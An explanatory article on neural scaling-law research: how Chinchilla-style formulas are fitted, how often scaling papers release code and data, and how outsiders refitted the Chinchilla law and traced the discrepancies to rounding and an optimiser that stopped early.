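# Code and Data Release in Machine-Learning Scaling Research

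## What does a scaling study produce, and what can be released from it?

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts a machine-learning model's performance from its size, the amount of data it trains on, or the amount of computation used to train it. To find one, researchers train from a handful to several hundred models, most of them small, measure how well each performs, and fit a curve to the results. Companies that build large AI systems then use the curve to decide how to set up a training run that they can afford only once.

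Four quantities recur in scaling research. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count (N) is the usual measure of its size. Tokens are the units of text, roughly words or pieces of words, that a language model trains on, and D is the number of them. Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. Loss is the model's error in predicting the next token, so lower is better.

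### One study from start to finish

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides a scaling study into four stages: designing the set of runs, training the models, evaluating them, and fitting a formula. The purpose is to extrapolate from the fitted formula to a larger model. Most later work copies a study from the AI company DeepMind, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The study is usually called Chinchilla, after the large model they built to test their answer.

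Each training run ends up as one row in a table. Here is an invented run table from a very small study:

| Run | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) | Tokens per parameter | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 8 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 80 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 200 million | 4 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 20 | 3.07 |
| 3 | 400 million | 2 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 5 | 3.11 |
| 4 | 400 million | 8 billion | 1.92 × 10¹⁹ | 20 | 2.80 |
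| 5 | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 20 | 2.53 |

Runs 1 to 3 use the same amount of compute but divide it differently between model size and training data. Run 2 has the lowest loss, so the best model size for this amount of compute is somewhere near 200 million parameters. Runs 4 and 5 show the effect of more compute. A real run table has more rows, but even a table of all the Chinchilla runs would take up only a few tens of kilobytes.

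The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the inherent unpredictability of text. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, where A sets its scale and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. B and β do the same for limited data. The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With α at 0.34, doubling a model's size cuts the size penalty by about a fifth.

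The formula also shows why the choice of runs matters. If every model in a study gets 20 tokens per parameter, D is always 20N, the data penalty becomes another power of N, and the two penalties are almost impossible to tell apart from the losses. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that, on Wikipedia text, the fitted value of A was 4.26 million when N and D rose together and 239 when they varied separately. A lopsided selection of runs can also skew the fit. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) refitted three datasets twice, once without the runs above 18 tokens per parameter and once without the runs below 22. Beyond 10²² FLOP, the first set of fits recommended fewer than 18 tokens per parameter and the second set more than 22.

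### The best split of compute

Once an analyst has the five coefficients, the best split of compute follows from school calculus. With C fixed, D equals C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

A larger N shrinks the second term. It also leaves fewer tokens to train on, which swells the third. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying through by N, gives

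$$\alpha A\,N^{-\alpha} = \beta B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta} = \beta B\,D^{-\beta}$$

In words, at the best split one per cent more parameters and one per cent more tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N, and then for D, yields

$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

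The best model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and the best number of tokens in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, model size and token count both grow as the square root of compute, so the tokens-per-parameter ratio is the same at every budget. If α is larger than β, the ratio rises with compute. A and B affect the ratio through G but don't affect the exponents, and E affects neither.

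Forecasters use the coefficients to convert a projection of compute into projections of loss, model size and demand for training data. They usually extrapolate orders of magnitude beyond the largest run in the fit, where a small change in an exponent can shift the projected demand for data by trillions of tokens.

### Chinchilla's three approaches

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, and only the third uses the full formula.

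Approach 1 fixes the model sizes and varies the length of training. The team trained models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. Every run gives a curve of loss against compute. At each of 1,500 compute values, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its N and D, then fitted power laws to these points. In the fits, N and D both grow as C^0.50.

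Approach 2, the IsoFLOP fit, holds compute constant. For each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the team trained models of many sizes, giving each just enough tokens to use up the budget. At each budget, the final losses form a U-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of model size, as runs 1 to 3 do in the invented table. A parabola fitted to the curve gives the best size (about 190 million parameters for those three runs), and a power law fitted to the nine best sizes gives exponents of 0.49 for N and 0.51 for D. The method is easy to carry out, and Meta and DeepSeek have both used it. But the curve is only roughly a parabola. Its two sides rise at different rates when α and β differ, and Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this biases the result even on noise-free data. With Chinchilla's own coefficients, the fit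 underestimates the best token count by 0.3 per cent when sizes range from half to twice the optimum, and by 5.1 per cent when they range from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum.

Approach 3, the parametric fit, estimates all five coefficients at once from the final losses of both sets of runs. It gave exponents of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D, which imply somewhat smaller models at large budgets.

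All three disagreed sharply with an influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which had put the exponent for N at 0.73. To test which was right, Hoffmann and colleagues used the compute budget of an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. This budget was about 190 times the largest IsoFLOP budget, and their estimates of the best model size for it ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla at the top of that range, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task. This result is good evidence that Gopher was too big for its budget, but much weaker evidence about the exact coefficients, because it compares only two large models.

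### How the parametric fit works

The fit starts from a guess at the five coefficients. For each run, the analyst calculates the loss that the formula predicts, then takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. Logarithms make the errors proportional, so a gap of 0.001 means an error of about 0.1 per cent whether the loss is 2 or 4. Analysts usually search over the logarithms of E, A and B, which keeps all three positive.

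Each gap z then incurs a penalty, the Huber loss (a standard tool in statistics, and a different thing from the loss of a model):

$$\text{Huber}_{\delta}(z) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 & \text{if } |z| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|z| - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \delta = 0.001$$

The Huber loss counts small gaps by their square and large gaps only in proportion to their size, so one botched run cannot pull the whole curve towards it. A gap of 0.1 adds about 0.0001 to the total, about a fiftieth of what it would add under the ordinary squared penalty. In the Chinchilla data, the runs with little compute fitted worst, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that the Huber loss in effect treated them as outliers, which gave the larger runs more influence on the fit.

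The analyst next looks for the coefficients with the smallest total penalty, usually with L-BFGS, an algorithm that moves downhill step by step, using the slope and a running estimate of the curvature to choose each step. It stops at the bottom of whatever valley it started in, and this problem can have many valleys. The analyst therefore runs it from a grid of starting points and keeps the best result. The standard grid has five values each for α, β and log E, and six each for log A and log B, which makes 4,500 starting points. The best of these results is not guaranteed to be the best possible. Mlodozeniec and Frei built a slower method that does have that guarantee, and compared it with a grid of 3,125 starts on four datasets from the literature. The grid's answers had a total penalty between 2 and 180 per cent above the true minimum.

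The last output is the error bars. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws a random sample of the runs, refits the formula, and repeats this many times; the spread of the resulting coefficients gives the interval. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 80 per cent of their data 100 times and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles. This interval reflects chance variation in which runs are in the table, but not the possibility that the formula is wrong, which may well be the bigger worry for a long extrapolation.

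### What a study can release

A paper usually prints the coefficients, the last product of this process, but may not release the materials behind them. The table is ordered from the least a study can release to the most. The costs are rough estimates for an outsider who already knows the field.

| Item | What an outsider can check | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded coefficients | Whether they imply roughly the split of compute that the paper recommends | Minutes |
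| Full-precision coefficients | The exact curve: its predicted loss and best split at any budget | Minutes |
| Run table | The coefficients, their intervals, the outliers and the choice of formula | A laptop and a few days' work |
| Analysis code | Whether the published numbers follow from the run table, and under which settings | An hour or so, if the code runs |
| Training code | How the team counted N and C and set up training; with hardware, whether a run gives the same loss again | Days of reading, then about 70 dollars to retrain run 5 above |
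| Checkpoints (saved copies of the models) | The recorded losses, and the losses on other text | Well under a dollar for a small model |
| Training corpus | Duplicates, overlap with test data, and exact retraining | Terabytes of storage, plus the cost of any retraining |

The seemingly small difference between the first two items matters. The Chinchilla paper prints β as 0.28, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a reanalysis from the research group Epoch AI, found the fuller value of 0.2849 in comments inside the paper's source files. They calculate that the rounding alone inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Rounding also changes the recommended model size. At Gopher's budget, the formula for the best split between model size and data gives 40 billion parameters with the fuller coefficients, which matches the figure Hoffmann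 and colleagues report, and 32 billion with the rounded ones.

The run table probably adds more for the effort of releasing it than any other single item. Refitting takes very little compute or code. Czech and colleagues ran 46,080 fits for one comparison of methods, and a basic version of their fitting program is about 70 lines of JavaScript. Outsiders can also use the rows to ask questions that the original team never asked. Two 2026 papers analyze 245 Chinchilla runs in ways that would have been impossible from the coefficients alone. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compares the Chinchilla formula with two general-purpose curve-fitting methods and concludes that the formula fits relatively poorly. *Neural Scaling Universality* fits the runs with a different formula, which replaces N with a model's width and depth.

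Besiroglu and colleagues had to digitise those 245 rows from a figure in the Chinchilla paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale has only 256 shades, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01. When the Chinchilla team trained five models of 1.1 billion parameters on different random subsets of the data, the final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.0026. The digitising error is therefore several times larger than the natural noise between runs.

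Analysis code matters because a written description of a fit leaves out details that seem too small to mention. For example, whether the analyst sums or averages the penalties can change when the optimiser stops, even though it doesn't move the minimum. This detail led to an error in the Chinchilla fit.

Training code settles similar questions about the runs, such as whether N includes the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. Li and colleagues found that leaving these parameters out changed the fitted law substantially on one of the two datasets they tried. They released their models, evaluation results and code, so a reader can repeat the comparison. Checkpoints let an outsider measure a loss again without training anything. This takes about two operations per parameter per token of test text.

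Costs begin with retraining. Czech and colleagues value 6.5 per cent of a 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run at 1.4 million dollars, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At that rate, the five runs in the invented table would together cost around 90 dollars, a single run at Chinchilla's largest IsoFLOP budget about 1,700 dollars, and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model about 330,000 dollars. Real prices could easily differ by a factor of two, and these estimates exclude salaries, failed runs and the search for good training settings.

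The corpus is the hardest item to release. MassiveText, the corpus used to train Chinchilla, is about 10.5 terabytes and fits on a few hard drives, but it includes 2.1 terabytes of books and a large scrape of the web, which a company may have no right to share. A public corpus can partly replace it. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their IsoFLOP fit on C4, a public collection of web text, both exponents were 0.50.

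### Reanalysis and retraining replication

Outsiders can use these materials for two kinds of check. A reanalysis refits an existing study's data to test whether the coefficients follow from the recorded losses, which requires a run table or a digitised substitute. A retraining replication trains new models to test whether the original losses were sound and whether the result recurs when someone else does the training. It requires a good description of the training, preferably the code.

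The dispute with Kaplan and colleagues shows that a reanalysis can miss problems in how the models were trained. Their study used the same learning-rate schedule for every model. (The schedule sets how large a model's adjustments are at each point in training, and it works best when it winds down just as training ends.) According to Hoffmann and colleagues, losses measured partway through such a schedule are too high, which makes short training runs look worse than they are and biases the result towards bigger models. Refitting those losses would have reproduced the problem, so new training runs were needed to expose it.

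When a retraining replication disagrees with the original study, the cause is hard to identify. It could be the corpus, the learning rate, the way of counting parameters, or the fit. With the original run table and analysis code, the replicator can at least test the fit in an afternoon, before paying for more training.

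## How often do scaling-law papers publish their code and data?

In the main survey of the subject, more than half of the papers released no code, no checkpoints and no scores. Li and colleagues, who presented the survey at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, went through 51 papers on scaling and recorded what each one described and what it released. Their totals were:

| What the paper provides | Papers | Share of 51 |
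|---|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 | 88% |
| A description of the training setup | 40 | 78% |
| A definition of the variables in the formula | 36 | 71% |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 | 57% |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 | 55% |
| Analysis code | 19 | 37% |
| Metric scores or checkpoints | 17 | 33% |

The papers describe the early stages of a study more often than the last one. Forty papers explain how the authors trained their models, but only 28 explain how they fitted the curve, although fitting takes the least compute of any stage and a few sentences would be enough to describe it. Fifteen papers don't explain how the authors counted parameters or compute, and the counting method alone can change the fitted law.

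Many papers don't report how many data points were used to fit each scaling law. Most of the papers that report this number used fewer than 50, so a table of all the training runs would fit on one page.

### A recount by type of release

The last row of the survey's totals combines checkpoints with metric scores (the measured losses or error rates), which are the survey's nearest equivalent to a run table. An appendix has separate yes-or-no entries for training code, analysis code, checkpoints and metric scores.

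The table below counts those entries again and splits the papers by where their authors worked. The split is approximate because the survey doesn't record affiliations.

| Released | All papers (51) | Company (26) | University (14) | Shared or other (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | 13 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Analysis code | 20 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Checkpoints | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Metric scores | 14 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
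| None of the four | 28 | 19 | 5 | 4 |

The recount gives 20 papers with analysis code, one more than Li and colleagues report. One of the 20 entries has an asterisk that they don't explain, and they presumably left that entry out of their count.

Only 13 papers released both metric scores and analysis code, which together let an outsider rerun the original fit. Seven others released analysis code but not the scores. Li and colleagues found neither analysis code nor the name of the curve-fitting method in 16 of the 45 papers with a quantified law, so readers have almost no information about where those coefficients came from.

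Three papers released all four items. They cover machine translation, models that link images to text, and image classifiers, but not general-purpose language models.

The best-known language-model studies did much worse. Li and colleagues mark three of them "no" in all four columns: the study by Kaplan and colleagues, the Chinchilla paper, and Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. The Kaplan and Llama 3 papers are also among the 16 that name no fitting method. A scaling study by the Chinese company DeepSeek also has a "no" in every column. Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download their finished models, but evidently kept back the small runs they used to plan them.

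Unreleased data limits what later research can test. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposed a new formula and tested it on five sets of published runs. It couldn't include Kaplan's runs because the raw data is not public, so it used runs by Porian and colleagues instead, who had trained models with a learning-rate schedule like Kaplan's. The Chinchilla runs were available only because Besiroglu and colleagues had digitised a figure.

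### The right total to divide by

Li and colleagues count 19 papers with analysis code but give two different totals for the papers surveyed. Their summary table has 51 papers, which makes the share 37 per cent, but in the text they write that "only 19 of 42 papers surveyed" have analysis code, which makes it 45 per cent. They don't explain the 42, which matches no other total in the survey and may be left over from an earlier draft. They also call the 23 papers that don't describe the fitting "a little over half", which is wrong for 51 papers but would be right for 42 or 45.

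The best denominator is probably 45, the number of papers with a quantified law. The appendix gives no formula for the other six, and a paper with no fitted formula has no analysis code to release. All six have a "no" in every column, so excluding them doesn't change the counts, but it raises the share with analysis code to 42 per cent, or 44 per cent if the asterisked entry is counted.

The share of papers with analysis code is between 37 and 48 per cent whichever count and total one uses, so the conclusion changes little. With 45 as the total, about 31 per cent of papers released metric scores and 18 per cent released checkpoints.

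### How far to trust the coding

A bigger worry is that Li and colleagues don't say how they chose the 51 papers, so the shares may not hold for scaling research as a whole. The collection covers language models, vision, speech, translation, recommendation systems and reinforcement learning. It includes famous papers from large companies, which release little, and may well lack many small, rarely cited studies. Li and colleagues also don't say who read the papers, whether a second reader checked the entries, or what counted as a "yes".

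Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained more than 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* to measure how much a language model gains from training on the same text several times. The survey's entry for this paper, based on an earlier version, is fairly easy to test. It has a "yes" for training code, analysis code and checkpoints, and a "no" for metric scores.

The "no" for Muennighoff and colleagues' study looks too harsh, at least by 2026. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) tested their formula on what they call the study's "public scaling sweep". They used every run of up to 64 passes through the data, a looser filter than the one Muennighoff and colleagues used to remove outliers, so they needed losses for runs that the original fit had left out. Bryant and Liu also refitted runs from the study.

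The scores may be hard to spot. The repository for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* consists mainly of Jupyter notebooks, which can hold code, data and plots together, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. At 45.8 megabytes, the repository is far too small to contain the models but large enough for a few hundred losses. The models are stored separately, on Hugging Face's *datablations* page, which lists 38 entries. Li and colleagues may have looked for a separate file of scores and found none. Someone may also have added material later, since the index records a change to the repository in June 2025, after the survey came out.

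Correcting this entry would raise the number of papers with metric scores from 14 to 15. The official total of 17 papers with scores or checkpoints would stay the same, because it already includes the study for its checkpoints. One of the 14 papers with scores, the reanalysis by Besiroglu and colleagues, arguably shouldn't count, because its scores are the digitised Chinchilla rows, which the team that trained the models didn't release. Making both changes would leave the number of papers with scores at 14.

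The survey has 204 of these entries, so checking one or two can't establish an error rate. Mistakes are probably most common in the metric-scores column, since a reader can easily miss losses in a notebook, a training log or an appendix. The share of papers with usable scores might be between a quarter and two fifths.

### Companies, universities and change over time

Universities released much more than companies. Nine of the 14 university papers (64 per cent) came with analysis code, compared with six of the 26 company papers (23 per cent). Metric scores came with 43 per cent of university papers and 12 per cent of company papers. The gap was much smaller for checkpoints, at 21 and 15 per cent. Five of the six OpenAI papers in the survey released none of the four items.

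Eight of the remaining 11 papers had both company and university authors, often students on internships, and could reasonably go in either group. Counting all eight as university papers would lower the university share with analysis code to 50 per cent, while counting them all as company papers would leave the company share almost unchanged at 24 per cent. Either way, the universities' rate is at least twice the companies'. The last three came from two non-profit groups and an independent researcher, and all three released both analysis code and scores.

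The comparison doesn't show why companies release less. Secrecy may be one reason. Another may be that several of the company papers are long reports on a finished model, in which the scaling law takes up only a few pages. These reports tend to cover the largest training runs. The survey records training budgets of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP or more for only four papers, those on Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM 2 (a Google model) and Llama 3, and it lists "no" in every column for all four. This matters for forecasting because a fit that includes larger runs needs less extrapolation.

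Large compute budgets and company ownership don't rule out release, though. Muennighoff, who worked at the company Hugging Face, and colleagues trained models with up to 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about three times the largest budget in Chinchilla's IsoFLOP runs. Their study is missing from the group of four because the survey has no compute figure for it.

Release also seems to have become more common. Among the 36 papers that the survey dates to 2023 or earlier, 10 released analysis code (28 per cent). Among the 14 dated 2024, nine did (64 per cent). For metric scores, the share rose from 22 to 36 per cent. (One paper has no date.)

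This is weak evidence of a trend. Each paper is dated by the version that Li and colleagues cite, and some of the 2024 papers had circulated for a year or more. Three of the nine papers with analysis code were attempts to settle the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla, and authors who check other people's work have a strong reason to be open about how they did it.

### What the checklist asks for

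Li and colleagues responded to these gaps with a checklist for authors. It has 24 questions in four groups:

- Five questions are about the formula: its form, the variables and coefficients in it, the principles behind it, and what it assumes about how the variables are related.
- Eight are about training. They cover the number and size of the models, the data, the way of counting parameters and compute, the choice of settings such as the learning rate, and whether the training code is public.
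- Five are about measurement, including which checkpoints the authors evaluated, on what text, and whether they adjusted the raw scores.
- Six are about the fit: the penalty function, the algorithm, its settings, its starting points, any runs the authors dropped, and how they judged whether the law was correct.

A paper that answered all these questions would be much easier to replicate than most of the 51. The questions about starting points and dropped runs are especially useful because Li and colleagues found in their own refits that such choices can change the result.

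But only four of the 24 questions are about release. They cover the training code, the checkpoints, the code for calculating model size and compute, and the code for any adjustment to the scores. None covers the run table or the curve-fitting program, so a team could answer every question in full and outsiders would still have to digitise a figure to get the data. The omission is odd because the survey itself counts metric scores and analysis code, and two more questions would fix it.

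The checklist is also voluntary. Conferences have their own reproducibility checklists, but those have to suit every kind of machine-learning paper and don't cover the details of a scaling fit.

### Comparison with machine learning generally

Scaling papers seem to release code less often than other machine-learning papers, although the available comparison is rough. Pineau and colleagues, who ran a reproducibility programme at NeurIPS, reported that about three quarters of the papers the conference accepted in 2019 linked to code, up from about half the year before. In the scaling survey, 22 of the 51 papers (43 per cent) released code of either kind.

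Differences between the two groups of papers could explain much of the gap. The NeurIPS papers all came from a conference that encouraged authors to share code, whereas the scaling survey goes back to 2017 and includes company reports, which were under no such pressure. Even when a paper links to code, the code may cover only the training or may not run, and it often comes without the numbers needed for a reanalysis.

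The 2026 paper *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* expanded the survey by Li and colleagues to 206 candidate papers and looked for studies that fit a law in both N and D and whose combinations of N and D could be recovered. It found 24. Many of the 206 papers presumably fit some other kind of law or none at all, so this is not a release rate of 12 per cent. Recovering a study's combinations of N and D is also a weaker test than having its losses, since a paper can list its model sizes and token counts without reporting any results.

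### What ten recent papers released

Ten papers from 2025 and 2026 show the current range of release practices. They can't be used to estimate a release rate, because papers with public data are easier to find and more likely to appear in later work. Each description covers the main materials that the paper, or someone who used its data, reports as public. More may be available.

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* has the most complete release in the group, with about 1,900 trained models, all their checkpoints, the training metrics, and the training and analysis code. Li and colleagues, whose survey is also a scaling study, released the same kinds of material. Releases like these are relatively easy when the models are small. The 1,900 models have 5 million to 77 million parameters, and the largest that Li and colleagues trained has 1 billion.

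Three other papers in the group have published runs at larger scales. The first is by Muennighoff and colleagues. The second, Farseer (2025), trained about 1,000 models, which Bryant and Liu describe as the largest open set of modern-scale runs made with a single training recipe. In the third, Gadre and colleagues trained models on far more data than the Chinchilla-optimal amount, up to about 640 tokens per parameter. Bryant and Liu used all three sets of runs to test their formula.

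Some researchers study existing models instead of training their own, which makes release simpler. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2025), Choshen, Zhang and Andreas gathered losses and test results for 485 published language models and released the collection. The paper also links to a repository with the code and experimental results.

*Prescriptive Scaling of LM Capabilities* also came with code and data, and an outsider has used them to rerun its analysis over 3,663 models. All six of the rerun's results for a training budget of 10²⁴ FLOP were within 0.0005 of the published values. But for one of the paper's tables, only one combination of three fitting settings gave a match that close. Without the released materials, someone guessing at those settings could easily have concluded that the table was wrong.

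The last three papers offer more limited or less certain access. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and link to their code, but refitting the scaling law quickly would also require the models' losses.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters using public software and data. The architecture and training software came from OLMo 3, an open language-model project, and the text came from its Dolma-3 corpus. Another team could therefore train very similar models. The paper also reports its coefficients with 95 per cent intervals, some of which are wide. The estimate for A, for example, is 205, with an interval from 90 to 676. A reader would need the losses of the individual runs to find out whether a different fitting method would narrow that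 interval.

The models in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) would be much harder to retrain. The study's more than 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, took 1,178 days of processor time on A100 chips. Most of the team worked at the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu, and for the main experiment they used what they call an industrial pre-training corpus, a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics, books, papers and code. An outsider without that corpus could only test whether the result recurs on different text. The paper's project page has interactive figures, which may be easier to extract numbers from than a printed plot.

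## What happened when outsiders refitted the Chinchilla scaling law?

In 2024, researchers outside DeepMind refitted the scaling law to the Chinchilla runs and got different coefficients. The causes were rounding in the printed paper and a mistake in DeepMind's fitting code. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the original fit implies an optimum of about 59 tokens per parameter and the new one about 18, much closer to the 20 that DeepMind used.

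The refit took more work than it should have because the original code and data were not released. NeurIPS asks authors whether they have included the code and data needed to reproduce their main results, and Hoffmann and colleagues answered no: "The code and the data are proprietary." They added that they had given clear instructions for reproducing the scaling method. Besiroglu and colleagues followed those instructions and got a different result.

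### Recovering the runs from a figure

The Chinchilla runs are public only as coloured dots in one of the paper's figures. DeepMind saved the figure as vector graphics, which store each dot's coordinates and colour as numbers instead of storing the image as a grid of pixels.

Besiroglu and colleagues converted the Chinchilla paper's PDF to SVG, a vector format that a short program can read, and extracted the position of each dot in the figure. They used the axis labels to convert these positions into model sizes and compute. (Their written description swaps the axes, but their released code has them right.) For the losses, they worked out pixel by pixel which loss each shade in the figure's colour bar stood for, then matched every dot to a shade. The figure doesn't show token counts, so these have to be calculated from D = C/(6N), where D is the token count, C is compute and N is model size.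 If a model's size is 1 per cent too high, its token count is therefore about 1 per cent too low.

They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs this way. The colours determine most losses to within about 0.01, and those at the top of the scale to within 0.015. The vertical axis, which gives model size, was a second source of error because it has no tick marks. They assumed that the middle of each label lined up with its value.

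Five of the runs, which used around 10¹⁹ FLOP and fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, had losses up to 70 per cent higher than those of other models with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't tell why and left them out of the main fit, which uses the other 240. They kept DeepMind's formula, penalty and grid of starting points.

### The old and new coefficients

The third column below has the fuller values from the paper's source files. The standard errors in the last column come from a bootstrap with 4,000 resamples.

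| Coefficient | As printed in 2022 | Fuller original value | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482 (125) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Exponent for N, β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.4565 | 0.513 (0.018) |

B changes the most, but its change is the least informative in the table. The standard error of B is more than half its value, and B rises and falls with β because a larger β requires a larger B to produce the same penalty over the range of the data. The changes in E and β matter more, at about four standard errors each, while A and α hardly change by that measure.

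For Run 5 in the invented table, which has 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the fuller original coefficients give a data penalty of 0.477 and the refit gives 0.356. The refit's floor, E, is higher by almost exactly the same amount, so the two formulas predict nearly identical losses of 2.531 and 2.530. In effect, the refit moves about 0.12 of loss from the data penalty, which more data can remove, to the irreducible floor.

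The difference is invisible at this scale but not at larger ones. For a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, further scaling could reduce loss by up to 0.23 under the original coefficients, but only 0.16 under the refit. Anyone forecasting returns to scale with the original formula would have overestimated the remaining improvement.

### Rounding

In the first version of their paper, Besiroglu and colleagues tested the original formula with the two-decimal exponents DeepMind had published. Its predictions were too high by 0.05 on average, more than three times the largest digitising error, and their own refit was more accurate for 90 per cent of the runs. They concluded that the original formula fitted its own data very poorly.

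That conclusion was too harsh. After finding the fuller values, they attributed most of the poor fit to rounding in their revised version. For Run 5, the printed coefficients give a predicted loss of 2.580, which is 0.05 higher than the prediction from the fuller ones. Dropping 0.0049 from an exponent matters because the exponent applies to a number in the billions.

The fuller coefficients still fit significantly worse than the best-fitting ones. On all 245 runs, a joint test of the five coefficients gives a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁵⁰. The exact p-value means little because the test assumes a normal distribution far out in the tails, but the gap is clearly too large to be due to chance.

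The Epoch team also made the rounding mistake in the first version of their paper. The headline formula there has exponents rounded to 0.35 and 0.37. With those values, the formula implies about 14 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget, although the team reported a ratio of about 20. Epoch's web page for the paper gives the exponents to four decimals.

### An optimiser that stopped early

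Rounding couldn't explain why the original coefficients weren't the best fit, and at first the Epoch team didn't know what did. They considered whether DeepMind had fitted losses from partway through training as well as final ones, but thought this unlikely because the paper describes using only final losses. They also suggested that DeepMind might have plotted the data incorrectly, which would make the digitised runs wrong too.

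Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, settled the question in a 2024 Twitter thread, which Besiroglu and colleagues cite in their revised version. The optimiser had stopped before it reached the best coefficients because DeepMind's code averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them up, as in the paper's formula.

Averaging the loss over runs instead of summing it doesn't move the minimum, but it does affect when the optimiser stops. Optimisers usually stop when the slope or the latest improvement falls below a fixed threshold. Averaging over 400 runs makes every slope 400 times smaller without changing that threshold. The slopes were already tiny because the Huber loss with δ = 0.001 limits the slope of each run's penalty, with respect to the predicted log loss, to 0.001. SciPy, a widely used Python library, treats a slope below 0.00001 as flat by default,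 so the optimiser can stop well short of the minimum.

The Epoch team deliberately made the same mistake with the digitised runs and recovered DeepMind's coefficients. This is strong evidence for Borgeaud's explanation. It also suggests that the digitising was reasonably accurate, because badly garbled data would be unlikely to produce the same wrong coefficients.

The refit also undermines an explanation in the original paper. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their parametric fit recommended smaller models than their other two approaches. They attributed this to a slight curve in the relationship between compute and the best model size, combined with the extra weight that the Huber loss gave the larger runs. The curve may well be real, but the parametric fit agrees with the other approaches when the optimiser runs to convergence, so there is little disagreement left to explain.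 Their explanation was plausible, which probably made the odd result look less like a bug.

### Intervals that were too narrow

The published error bars were another clue. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the exponent for N lay between 0.454 and 0.455 (the 10th and 90th percentiles of their bootstrap). From 240 runs, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated its standard error at 0.018, which gives an interval of the same kind with a width of

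$$2 \times 1.28 \times 0.018 \approx 0.046$$

This interval is 46 times as wide as the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published width would take about 46², or 2,100, times as many runs, roughly 500,000 in total. Besiroglu and colleagues rounded the ratio up to 50 and got 600,000. DeepMind had probably trained between 400 and 500 models.

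The intervals still look too narrow under assumptions more favourable to DeepMind. The paper gives the endpoints to three decimal places, so the true width could have been almost 0.002. If DeepMind drew each 80 per cent sample without replacement, the samples would have overlapped so much that the estimates varied only about half as much as in a standard bootstrap. Even with both allowances, an interval this narrow would require more than 30,000 runs.

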